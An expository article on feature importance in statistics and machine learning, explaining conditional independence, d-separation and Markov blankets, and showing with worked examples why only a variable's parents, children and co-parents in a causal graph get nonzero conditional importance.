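# Conditional independence as the standard for zero feature importance: which variables in a causal graph should count

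## Feature importance, conditional independence and causal graphs: the terms needed

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much an input variable matters for an outcome. The data usually form a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. One column holds the outcome Y, and the others hold the features X_1 to X_p. An analyst trains a model to predict Y and then computes a score for each feature X_j, often by checking how much worse the predictions become without it. Some analysts use the scores to decide which variables are worth measuring, while others hope to learn about the process that produced the data.

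Different importance scores can rank the same features differently. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use a bike rental data set with 731 observations and 12 features, such as temperature, season and wind speed. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts the daily number of rentals well, with an R² of 0.90 on test data. Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much the model's error rises after shuffling a feature's column. Leave one covariate out (LOCO) measures how much the error rises after refitting the model without the feature. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the six most important features, but in different orders. Both calculations can be correct because the two scores measure different things, and the word "importance"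 is too vague to show which one the analyst wanted.

Under one widely used standard for zero feature importance, a feature should score zero exactly when it is conditionally independent of the outcome given a chosen set of other variables. If that set contains all the other features, a causal graph (a diagram of causes and effects) is enough to work out which features should score above zero. Stating this precisely requires terms from probability theory and causal graph theory.

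The scores discussed here are global, meaning that they concern the whole data set. A local score concerns a single prediction, such as why the model forecast so few rentals for one particular Tuesday. A storm warning might decide the forecast on three days of the year but contribute almost nothing to accuracy over the whole year. The paper on *xplainfi* (2026), a package for computing importance scores in the statistical language R, cautions that a feature's importance does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the outcome. For example, a symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease even though the disease causes the symptom.

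### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables X and Y are independent when the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. In symbols, for all values x and y,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y).

Conditional independence is the same relation with the value of a third variable, or of a whole set of variables, held fixed. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

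for all x and y and for every z that has positive probability. The usual shorthand is X ⟂ Y | Z. Dividing both sides by P(x | z) gives a form closer to the concerns of prediction:

P(y | x, z) = P(y | z).

If x and y are conditionally independent given z, x doesn't help predict y once z is known. The relation is symmetric, so y doesn't help predict x then either.

Neither kind of independence implies the other. Suppose a study covers 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers, and records who has yellow-stained fingers and who has lung cancer. The counts in this table are invented.

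| Group | Fingers | People | With lung cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | yellow | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Smokers | not yellow | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Non-smokers | yellow | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Non-smokers | not yellow | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Everyone | yellow | 700 | 61 | 8.7% |
| Everyone | not yellow | 1,300 | 49 | 3.8% |

In the study as a whole, people with yellow fingers have lung cancer more than twice as often as people without them, so the two variables are dependent. But among smokers, lung cancer is equally common with or without yellow fingers, and the same is true among non-smokers. Yellow fingers and lung cancer are therefore conditionally independent given smoking.

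Whether yellow fingers are an important feature depends on the conditioning set, which is the set of variables taken as already known when judging the feature. Yellow fingers have marginal importance, which is judged with an empty conditioning set, but they have no conditional importance when the set includes smoking. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who faces the same choice with biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether measuring a given one is still necessary when all the others are available.

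### Causal graphs

A causal graph displays which variables directly cause which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point, hence the technical name, directed acyclic graph or DAG. A variant of the lung cancer network in Yu, Liu and Li (2018), *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, has nine variables and eight arrows:

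- peer pressure → smoking
- smoking → yellow fingers
- smoking → lung cancer
- genetics → lung cancer
- lung cancer → coughing
- lung cancer → fatigue
- allergy → coughing
- coughing → cough medicine

The terms for positions in a graph come from family trees. Smoking and genetics are the parents of lung cancer, and coughing and fatigue are its children. Its ancestors are all the variables with a path of forward arrows to it, which include peer pressure as well as the two parents. Its descendants are all the variables it can reach along such a path, which are the two children and cough medicine. Allergy is a co-parent of lung cancer because both are direct causes of coughing.

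Many authors write "spouse" for co-parent, but in work on hidden variables the word means something else. In *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024), spouses are two variables that share an unobserved cause, and a double-headed arrow connects them. A graph with only single-headed arrows, like the one above, rests on the assumption that it includes every common cause of two or more of its variables.

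### Open and blocked paths

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it can carry dependence from one end to the other, and blocked otherwise. Conditioning on a variable can block an open path or open a blocked one, depending on which of three ways the path's arrows meet at that variable.

The first case is a chain, such as peer pressure → smoking → lung cancer. The path is open unless we condition on smoking. People under more peer pressure smoke more and so get lung cancer more often. Conditioning on smoking blocks the path. Among people with the same smoking habits, peer pressure carries no further information about cancer, if the graph is right and peer pressure affects cancer in no other way.

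A common cause behaves like a chain. The path yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer is open at first, and conditioning on smoking blocks it, which is the pattern in the table. Because chains and common causes imply the same independences, we cannot tell them apart from data on the three variables alone.

Conditioning on a common effect has the opposite effect. The path lung cancer → coughing ← allergy is blocked at first, because the two causes are independent, and conditioning on coughing opens it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have lung cancer and 200 have an allergy. Independence requires that 20 have both. If, for simplicity, people cough if and only if they have at least one of the two conditions, then 280 people cough, and 100 of them, or 36%, have lung cancer. Among coughing patients with an allergy, the probability of cancer falls to 20 in 200, or 10%. Among those without an allergy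 it rises to 100%, because only cancer can explain their cough. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, calls this effect "explaining away" or Berkson's paradox.

A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads on a path meet. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path. For example, if the collider is having a cough, taking cough medicine is a descendant. A person who takes the medicine probably has a cough, so learning about the medicine means learning indirectly about the cough.

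### d-separation

Longer paths consist of these patterns strung together, and a single blocked point is enough to block the whole path. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of the following holds:

- the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The "d" stands for "directional".

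Only one path connects yellow fingers and allergy: yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer → coughing ← allergy. When Z is empty, the collider at coughing blocks this path. Adding coughing to Z opens it, because the collider no longer blocks it and neither smoking nor lung cancer does. Having only cough medicine in Z also opens the path. If Z contains both coughing and smoking, smoking blocks the path. Enlarging the conditioning set can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one, so knowing more variables does not always make the remaining ones less informative.

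Tracing paths by hand is impractical on a large graph. Geiger, Verma and Pearl's *d-Separation* gives an algorithm that finds every variable d-separated from a given one, and its running time is proportional to the number of arrows.

The criterion is also useful for regression. The blog post gives an example in which an outcome is regressed on three variables, and two of them d-separate the outcome from the third. It concludes from the graph, without any data, that the third variable's coefficient must be zero.

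### The Markov condition and faithfulness

d-separation is a property of arrows, and conditional independence is a property of probabilities. Two assumptions connect them. The Markov condition states that every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Faithfulness states that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies.

An equivalent way to put the Markov condition is that the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable:

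P(v_1, ..., v_n) = P(v_1 | parents of v_1) · ... · P(v_n | parents of v_n).

For the graph above, the factor for lung cancer is its probability given smoking and genetics, and the factor for coughing is its probability given lung cancer and allergy. The condition directly gives at most one conditional independence for each variable, but these imply many more by the laws of probability. Jeong and colleagues give an example of a graph with about ten variables that implies 35,787 conditional independences.

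Verma and Pearl (1988), in *Causal Networks*, showed that d-separation is sound, meaning that under the Markov condition, if Z d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Geiger and colleagues state a theorem that adds a partial converse. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, then at least one distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph makes them dependent given Z. The distribution behind a given data set may still make them independent. The faithfulness assumption rules this out, so under both assumptions d-separation and conditional independence are equivalent. Faithfulness can fail, for example when one feature duplicates another or when two causal effects cancel.

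### Markov blankets and Markov boundaries

A Markov blanket of Y is a set of variables M such that Y is conditionally independent of all the remaining variables given M. For prediction this means that

P(y | all other variables) = P(y | m),

so a forecaster who has the blanket can ignore the rest. Blankets are plentiful. The set of all the other variables is trivially one, and adding further variables to a blanket always produces another blanket. The more informative notion is that of a Markov boundary, which is a Markov blanket from which one cannot remove anything: no proper subset of it is still a blanket. Both concepts go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

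A causal graph makes a Markov blanket easy to find. Under the Markov condition, a variable's parents, children and co-parents together form a Markov blanket of it, and under faithfulness this set is its only Markov boundary (Liu and Liu, 2018, *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*). For lung cancer, the set is smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy, and these features should score above zero when the conditioning set is all the other features. Peer pressure, yellow fingers and cough medicine are outside the set. Allergy neither causes lung cancer nor results from it, and does not help predict lung cancer on its own. It is in the set because it also causes coughing, so knowing whether a person has an allergy changes how strongly a cough indicates lung cancer.

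Liu and Liu distinguish "Markov blanket" from "Markov boundary", but many authors use "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. They include Yu and colleagues, as well as Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), who note the other convention in a footnote to *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*. The claim that "the Markov blanket is unique" makes sense only in this narrower usage, and even then it needs an assumption such as faithfulness. Without one, a variable may have several Markov boundaries, as Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*.

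## The rule that a feature adding no information gets zero importance

Let ψ_j be the importance score of feature X_j, Y the outcome and Z the conditioning set. The zero-importance rule is

ψ_j = 0 if and only if X_j ⟂ Y | Z.

In most of the literature Z contains all the other features, written X_-j. The "if and only if" combines two requirements:

- **No false alarms:** if X_j is conditionally independent of Y given Z, its score is zero.
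- **No misses:** if the score of X_j is zero, X_j is conditionally independent of Y given Z.

Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since scoring every feature zero avoids false alarms and scoring every feature one avoids misses. Analysts rely on there being no false alarms when they read a positive score as a sign that a feature carries information of its own, and on there being no misses when they drop a feature because it scores zero.

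The rule determines which features get zero importance, but not how large the positive scores should be. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) give the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area, which carry overlapping information. Some analysts will want a score that marks both features down for the overlap and others will not, but both kinds of score can obey the rule. The rule applies to the true distribution of the data, not to a sample, so a score computed from 200 rows will rarely be exactly zero, even for a column of random numbers.

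### Marginal and conditional null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim of "no effect" that a statistical test tries to reject. Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, distinguish two of them for feature importance:

- marginal: X_j ⟂ {Y, X_-j}
- conditional: X_j ⟂ Y | X_-j

The marginal hypothesis is stricter than independence from the outcome, because X_j must be independent of the outcome and the other features taken together. It implies the conditional hypothesis, since if learning X_j never changes the joint distribution of Y and X_-j, it cannot change the distribution of Y given X_-j. The converse is false. For example, yellow fingers are independent of lung cancer given smoking, but they are not independent of smoking. Rejecting the marginal hypothesis therefore doesn't show whether X_j is related to the outcome, the other features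 or both.

Blesch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which a variable C causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. They train a random forest to predict Y from C and X with a sample size of 200, and repeat this 1,000 times. Their marginal score is PFI, and their conditional score is the conditional predictive impact, which two of them had introduced in 2021. It measures how much the model's loss rises when a feature is replaced by a knockoff, a synthetic copy that mimics the feature's relation to the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. PFI gives importance to both C and X, whereas the conditional score gives importance only to C.

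The choice of score only partly explains this result. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about noise, that PFI is zero for a conditionally independent feature when computed on the optimal predictor, the function with the lowest possible expected loss. The best prediction from C and X ignores X, so shuffling X does not increase the loss. X's nonzero PFI must therefore come from the fitted forest, whose predictions did vary with X.

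*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) shows how a forest comes to rely on such a feature. Each split in a tree uses one feature from a random subset, and a correlated feature can stand in for an influential one that is missing from the subset. In the paper's simulation, one feature had a coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.9 with three influential features. When each split had several candidate features, the trees used this feature for their first split more often than they used uncorrelated features with coefficients of −5.

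### Strong and weak relevance

The conditional standard is older than the current debate about importance scores. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tested four definitions of a relevant feature on a small example with five binary features. X_4 is always the opposite of X_2, and X_5 is always the opposite of X_3, which leaves eight possible cases, all equally likely. Y is 1 when exactly one of X_1 and X_2 is 1. Predicting Y therefore requires X_1 and either X_2 or X_4, while X_3 and X_5 are useless.

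| A feature is relevant if... | Relevant features in the puzzle |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for Y | X_1 |
| Y depends on it when nothing else is known | none |
| it depends on Y and the other features taken together | all five |
| Y depends on it given all the other features | X_1 |

Judging each feature alone misses even X_1, because Y is 1 in half the cases whatever the value of X_1. Testing a feature against Y and the other features together amounts to testing the marginal hypothesis of Blesch and colleagues. That test flags the useless X_5 only because it mirrors X_3. Conditioning on all the other features correctly picks out X_1, but groups X_2 and X_4 with X_3 and X_5.

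John and colleagues responded by defining two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if Y depends on it given all the other features. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but Y depends on it given some subset of the others. Any remaining feature is irrelevant. In the puzzle, X_2 and X_4 are weakly relevant, since either one together with X_1 determines Y.

When the conditioning set contains all the other features, a score that obeys the zero-importance rule is positive for exactly the strongly relevant features. A zero may mean that a feature is useless, or only that the others can replace it. Peer pressure, yellow fingers and cough medicine in the lung cancer graph are replaceable. The difference matters when features are deleted by score, because removing either X_2 or X_4 alone from the puzzle loses no information about Y, but removing both makes Y unpredictable.

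Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, restated strong relevance in terms of prediction. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone worsens the optimal Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most probable class. This definition is slightly narrower than the one based on probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 60% when the barometer is steady and 90% when it is falling, and both readings are equally common. The best classifier predicts rain every day and is right 75% of the time, with or without the barometer. The barometer is still informative, because it reduces the average squared error of the best probability forecast from 0.1875 to 0.165.

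Relevance in this sense is a property of the data, and Kohavi and John warn against confusing it with usefulness to a particular learning algorithm. In one of their examples, Y is 1 if X_3 is 1 or if X_1 and X_2 are both 1, and all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the algorithm can only learn rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule uses X_3 alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features makes the rule worse.

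### From a permutation scheme to an axiom

Strobl and colleagues applied the conditional hypothesis to permutation scores. They asked which null hypothesis would make shuffling a column harmless, in the sense that it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Shuffling X_j across all rows is harmless if X_j is independent of Y and the other features jointly, so a positive score may reflect nothing more than correlation among the features. Shuffling X_j only among rows with the same values of the other features is harmless under conditional independence, and Strobl and colleagues built their new score on this scheme. (They treat joint independence as equivalent to two separate independences, of X_j from Y and of X_j from the other features. It is stronger: in the puzzle, X_1 meets both of the separate conditions but not the joint one.)

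In their motivating example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. The correlation disappears among patients whose illness is similarly severe, so once severity is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of mortality. Strobl and colleagues hold that most applications call for this conditional view, but a later letter to the editor, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, describes high marginal scores for merely correlated features as "not outright wrong". Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the difference between conditional and marginal importance as a matter of degree and add a threshold that moves the score towards one or the other.

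Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature "null" if Y is independent of it given all the other features. Under weak regularity conditions the features that are not null form the Markov boundary of Y. The definition also matches a familiar one from regression. In a generalized linear model, the outcome's distribution depends on the features only through a weighted sum β_1X_1 + ... + β_pX_p. Candès and colleagues prove that X_j is then null exactly when β_j = 0, provided that the other features never determine any feature perfectly. Logistic regression shows why. The odds that Y = 1 are

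exp(β_1x_1 + ... + β_px_p),

so with the other features fixed, x_j affects the odds only through the factor exp(β_jx_j). If β_j is zero, this factor is always 1. If β_j is not zero, the odds change whenever x_j does, and X_j is informative as long as it can still vary.

The proviso is necessary. Let X_1 be a normal variable, let X_2 be 1 when X_1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and give each a coefficient of 1. X_2 is null despite its nonzero coefficient, because X_1 determines X_2.

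Candès and colleagues also answer a common defence of marginal tests in genetics. Correlated genetic variants tend to lie close together on the genome, so a "discovery" that is merely correlated with an important variant still points to the right region. They accept that this is useful, but object that the discovery is then a region rather than a variant, so an error rate that counts variants can be badly misleading. The objection is to the error rate, not to marginal screening itself, so it does not apply to a geneticist who reports regions and counts errors by region.

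Reyero Lobo and colleagues made the condition a requirement for importance measures in general. Their "minimal axiom" is the zero-importance rule, conditioned on all the other features. They call it minimal because it allows different views on how to rank the important features. All scores that satisfy it share the same null hypothesis, so analysts can use existing tests of conditional independence to decide which features to keep.

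Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define a "null importance" as a statement about the whole population that specifies what makes a feature irrelevant. Conditional independence is one such statement. Others are that the feature is independent of the outcome on its own, that the best achievable predictions are no worse without it, that a prediction function does not depend on it, or that intervening on it has no effect on the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues regard none of these as universally correct and say the choice depends on the scientific question. On this view, a score that violates the minimal axiom is at fault only if an analyst uses it to answer the conditional question. Applying the rule to every importance score would require a further argument about what importance means.

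### The argument for the rule

The argument has three premises:

1. A feature is important to the extent that it contributes to predicting the outcome.
2. Its contribution is whatever the best possible prediction loses when the feature goes and all the others stay.
3. If the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given the others, the prediction loses nothing.

Tying importance to prediction is a choice about what "importance" means. Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend it by citing a consensus in the literature that importance should at least be related to predictive power, but people who want to know about causal effects can reject it. Measuring a feature's contribution by removing it from the full set is also a choice, and some prefer to credit a feature with what it adds to smaller sets.

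If X_j is conditionally independent of Y given the other features, dropping it does not raise the lowest achievable expected loss, whatever the loss function. For each case, the optimal predictor picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the distribution of Y given the features. Dropping X_j leaves that distribution unchanged, so the best prediction and its expected loss also stay the same.

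However, the three premises establish only that there are no false alarms. To rule out misses as well, removing a feature must increase the loss whenever the outcome depends on it, and this is not true of every loss function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, in which Y is normal with mean X_1 and variance X_2, and the two features are independent. For example, Y could be a train's delay, with X_1 setting the average delay and X_2 setting how much delays vary. A forecaster minimizing squared error should always predict X_1, so removing X_2 does not increase the error. Yet X_2 is informative about Y, and a passenger with a connection to catch would want to know it.

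One remedy is to make assumptions about the data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that Y = m(X) + ε, where m(X) is the expected value of Y given the features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of X. For a binary outcome, they assume instead that the probability of Y = 1 is a one-to-one function of some function m(X). They show that in either case X_j is conditionally independent of Y exactly when m does not vary with X_j. They call these assumptions standard, which is fair, but the regression assumption excludes every outcome whose spread changes with the features, including the train delays.

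The other remedy is to predict the full probability distribution of Y. Raskutti and colleagues do this and measure the loss with a strictly proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. Removing X_j then leaves the lowest achievable expected loss unchanged if and only if X_j is conditionally independent of Y given the other features.

This result also requires a class of predictors that contains the true distribution, both with X_j and, where X_j is not needed, without it. Suppose X_1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X_2 = X_1², and Y = X_2. X_2 adds no information once X_1 is known. But a linear model can predict Y perfectly with X_2 and cannot do so from X_1 alone, so removing X_2 increases the loss within the class of linear models. X_2 therefore gets positive importance even though it adds no information, because the best linear prediction from X_1 is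 not the best possible prediction.

### Explaining the outcome and explaining a model's output

Y can be either the real outcome or the output of a model, Ŷ = f(X). A doctor may ask whether a biomarker adds information about a disease beyond what other tests provide, while an auditor of the hospital's software may ask whether its predictions depend on the biomarker. Blesch and colleagues describe the first question as investigating the structure of the data and the second as investigating the behaviour of a model.

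A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so when the other features are fixed at some value x_-j, the output f(X_j, x_-j) is a function of X_j alone. That output can be independent of X_j only if it is constant. The score should therefore be zero exactly when, for each x_-j, f does not vary over the values of X_j that occur together with x_-j.

The words "where data occur" affect the score when two features are identical. Raskutti and colleagues consider the case X_1 = X_2 with the function f(x_1, x_2) = ½x_1 + ½x_2. Changing x_1 from 0 to 2 while x_2 stays at 0 raises f from 0 to 1, but the point (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Once X_2 is fixed, X_1 cannot vary, so its score should be zero, and the same holds for X_2. An auditor who wants to know how the software would respond to unusual inputs needs a stricter definition, under which a feature is unimportant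 only if f does not depend on it at any input.

Raskutti and colleagues also give conditions under which conditional independence is equivalent to a zero slope, that is, to ∂f/∂x_j = 0 almost everywhere in the data:

- **Deterministic outcome:** Y = f(X), without noise.
- **Regularity:** with the other features fixed, f is absolutely continuous in x_j, so that one can recover its changes by adding up its slopes.
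- **Rich support:** given the other features, X_j has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere on its range.
- **Non-redundancy:** the other features do not determine X_j.

The proof also requires that the range of X_j have no gaps, a condition they do not list. Suppose X_j falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and f is 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper. The slope is zero wherever data occur, but X_j completely determines the output. The version of the rule without slopes handles this case correctly and also covers categorical features, for which slopes have no meaning.

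A feature can have zero importance for the outcome but not for the model, or the reverse. In the common-cause simulation, X adds no information about Y beyond C, but the forest's output varies with X. In Kohavi and John's example, X_1 and X_2 are strongly relevant to the outcome, but the best "and" rule doesn't use them.

Whether a badly fitted forest's reliance on X counts as an error depends on what the importance score is meant to explain. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want to understand the outcome, and they use the model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. They therefore treat the reliance as an estimation error and expect it to shrink as the forest approaches the optimal predictor. Someone auditing the forest itself would report the same reliance as a finding.

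## Which variables in a causal graph get nonzero importance

Take a score that obeys the zero-importance rule, with all the other features in the conditioning set. A causal graph then settles which features can score above zero: the parents, children and co-parents of the outcome. The claim has two halves, which rest on different assumptions:

- If X_j is not a parent, child or co-parent of Y, then X_j ⟂ Y | X_-j, so X_j scores zero. This half needs only the Markov condition.
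- If X_j is a parent, child or co-parent of Y, then X_j and Y are dependent given X_-j, so X_j scores above zero. This half needs faithfulness too.

In *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, Pellet and Elisseeff (2008) call the combined statement "total conditioning" and prove it by checking which paths can stay open. The proof assumes that the graph includes every common cause of two or more of its variables, and that every variable in it except Y is a feature.

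### Which paths stay open

Conditioning on everything else makes any path between X_j and Y easy to check, because every variable between them on the path is in the conditioning set.

1. A middle variable that is not a collider blocks the path, since it is in the conditioning set. The path can therefore be open only if all its middle variables are colliders.
2. Two neighbours on a path cannot both be colliders. The arrow between them would need a head at each end, and arrows in a directed acyclic graph have only one.
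3. An open path therefore has at most one middle variable.
4. If it has none, it is a single arrow, and X_j is a parent or a child of Y. If it has one, it must be X_j → C ← Y, and X_j is a co-parent.

When X_j is none of these, the other features block every path between X_j and Y, and so d-separate them. Under the Markov condition, X_j and Y are then conditionally independent given those features, by the soundness theorem of Verma and Pearl. This proves the first half.

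For the second half, suppose X_j is in the blanket. If X_j is a parent or child of Y, the arrow between them has no middle variable to block it. If X_j is a co-parent, the path X_j → C ← Y is open because the collider C is in the conditioning set. In both cases, the other features do not d-separate X_j from Y, so by faithfulness X_j and Y are dependent given those features.

Step 2 fails when the graph has hidden common causes, which double-headed arrows represent. Suppose Y ↔ V ↔ W ← U. Both V and W are colliders, so conditioning on them opens the path, and U belongs to the blanket although it is three steps from Y. Under the general rule Li and colleagues give, which assumes faithfulness, the blanket includes the usual members, every variable that Y or one of its children can reach along double-headed arrows alone, and the parents of all those variables. Features far from the outcome can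 therefore get positive scores when there are hidden causes.

### The first half by algebra

Bishop (2006), in *Graphical Models*, reaches the first half without mentioning paths. Under the Markov condition the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable. To get the distribution of Y given all the features, divide this product by its sum over the possible values of Y. Any factor that does not contain y appears above and below the line and cancels. The value y appears only in the factor for Y itself and in the factors for its children, so

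P(y | x_1, ..., x_p) ∝ P(y | parents of Y) · P(c_1 | parents of c_1) · ... · P(c_k | parents of c_k),

where c_1 to c_k are the children of Y. For lung cancer in the earlier graph, the right-hand side is

P(cancer | smoking, genetics) · P(coughing | cancer, allergy) · P(fatigue | cancer).

Allergy remains because the factor for coughing depends on it. Peer pressure, yellow fingers and cough medicine cancel out, so changing them while holding the other features fixed cannot change the probability of cancer.

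Unlike path tracing, the formula also shows how to combine the information in the blanket. But it cannot prove the second half, because a variable can appear in a formula without affecting the result.

### Why the second half needs faithfulness

An arrow allows two variables to be dependent given everything else, but it does not guarantee that they are. Suppose that X causes Y, and that both cause Z:

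- Y = X + noise
- Z = X + Y + noise

Let X and the two noise terms be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who knows X and Z has two equally good estimates of Y, namely X and Z − X. The best prediction is their average, Z/2, which does not depend on X, even though X is both a parent and a co-parent of Y. The zero-importance rule correctly gives X a score of zero, because X adds nothing to a prediction from Z. But this zero does not imply that the graph has no arrow between X and Y.

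Li and Oliva (2020), in *Dynamic Feature Acquisition with Arbitrary Conditional Flows*, overlook this possibility. They state the theorem for discrete, continuous and mixed variables without assuming faithfulness. They argue in the proof that because a variable and its parent are dependent, the two are also dependent given all the other variables. X and Y above are a counterexample. The theorem is correct if faithfulness is assumed, but a reader could easily take it to hold for every distribution.

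Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov (2003), in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*, found a related gap in the published proof for Grow-Shrink, an algorithm that builds a blanket by adding variables one at a time and then removing the superfluous ones. The proof assumes only that the blanket is unique. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins shows heads, the blanket is unique and consists of both coins. But each coin alone is independent of Y, so Grow-Shrink never adds the first one.

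Without faithfulness, the features with positive scores are still all in the graph's blanket, but they may not fill it. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, make the corresponding point about blankets: under the Markov condition alone, the minimal blanket in the distribution is a subset of the one in the graph. (This is safe when the distribution has only one Markov boundary.)

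The theorem requires less than faithfulness, however, because faithfulness concerns every possible conditioning set and the theorem uses only the largest one. In Lee and colleagues' main example, Y depends on three fair coins, and with probability 0.9 it records whether the number of heads is odd. No single coin or pair of coins carries any information about Y, which badly violates faithfulness. But given the other two coins, the third raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 90%. All three coins therefore have positive conditional importance, as the graph implies. The same is true of the two-coin example, so Grow-Shrink fails there because its conditioning sets are small.

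### A worked example with six features

The following graph has one feature in each of the three blanket roles and three features outside the blanket:

- A → P → Y → C → D
- P → B
- S → C

Each variable is the sum of its parents and a noise term of its own:

- P = A + e_P
- Y = P + e_Y
- B = P + e_B
- C = Y + S + e_C
- D = C + e_D

A and S have no parents. They and the five noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The Markov blanket of Y consists of its parent P, child C and co-parent S.

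Bishop's formula gives the best prediction. The factors that contain y are the density of Y given P and the density of C given Y and S, whose product is proportional to

exp(−(y − p)²/2) · exp(−(c − y − s)²/2).

The first factor is largest at y = p and the second at y = c − s. Multiplying them gives a normal density centred halfway between the two, with variance 1/2. The best prediction of Y is therefore

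(P + C − S)/2,

and its expected squared error is 0.5. Without any features the error would be 3, the variance of Y.

P and C − S are two readings of Y with independent errors, each with variance 1. Combining such readings adds their precisions (1 divided by the error variance). The combined precision here is 1 + 1 = 2, so the error of the combined prediction is 1/2. The same arithmetic gives the error of the best prediction from the other five features when one is dropped.

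Without P, the best prediction of Y is 0.2A + 0.2B + 0.6(C − S). A and B each measure P with an error variance of 1, so their average estimates P with an error variance of 1/2. Using that average to estimate Y adds the variance of e_Y, which raises the error variance to 3/2 and makes the precision 2/3. Adding the precision of C − S gives 5/3, so the error variance of the best prediction is 0.6.

**Without C**, the best prediction uses D instead. D − S equals Y plus the two noise terms e_C and e_D, so its error variance is 2 and its precision is 1/2. Combining it with P gives a precision of 3/2 and an error of 2/3. The best prediction is (2P + D − S)/3.

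Without S, C measures Y with error S + e_C, which has variance 2. The total precision is again 3/2, so the prediction error is 2/3. The best prediction of Y is (2P + C)/3.

**Without A, B or D.** P, C and S are all still available, so the best prediction and its error stay the same.

These rises in error are the features' LOCO scores, computed on optimal predictors. For comparison, the best prediction of Y from a feature X alone explains cov(X, Y)²/var(X) of Y's variance. A variable's variance is the number of independent terms in its full sum, and its covariance with Y is the number of terms it shares with Y = A + e_P + e_Y. For example, C = A + e_P + e_Y + S + e_C has five terms and shares three with Y, so C alone explains 3²/5 = 1.8 of Y's variance of 3.

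| Feature | Relation to Y | Variance | Covariance with Y | Variance of Y explained alone | Rise in error when dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | parent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| C | child | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| S | co-parent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| A | parent of P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | another child of P | 3 | 2 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 0 |
| D | child of C | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column is positive for exactly the three members of the blanket. The features rank very differently in the column before it. D alone explains half the variance of Y but has no conditional importance. S alone explains none of the variance, so screening features one at a time would discard it first, yet it ties for the highest conditional score.

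Squared error can miss a feature that affects only the spread of Y, as in the train-delay example. This cannot happen here, because in a linear model with normal noise the spread of Y does not depend on the values of the features.

### Why the parent scores lowest

P is the only direct cause of Y among the features, yet it has the lowest of the three positive scores. The size of its weight does not explain this, since P, C and S enter the best prediction with weights of ½, ½ and −½. What differs is how well the other features can reconstruct each of them. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) expresses the LOCO score under squared error as an expected conditional variance. For a linear model with normal noise this becomes

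LOCO score = weight² × variance of the feature given the other features.

Given the other five features, P has a variance of only 0.4, because A, B and C − S all carry information about it. The corresponding variances of C and S are both 2/3. Multiplying by the squared weight of 1/4 gives 0.1, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the table. The paper also shows that redrawing a feature from its distribution given the others measures the same quantity, doubled, so the CFI scores of P, C and S on the optimal predictor would be 0.2, 1/3 and 1/3. The other three features would still score zero.

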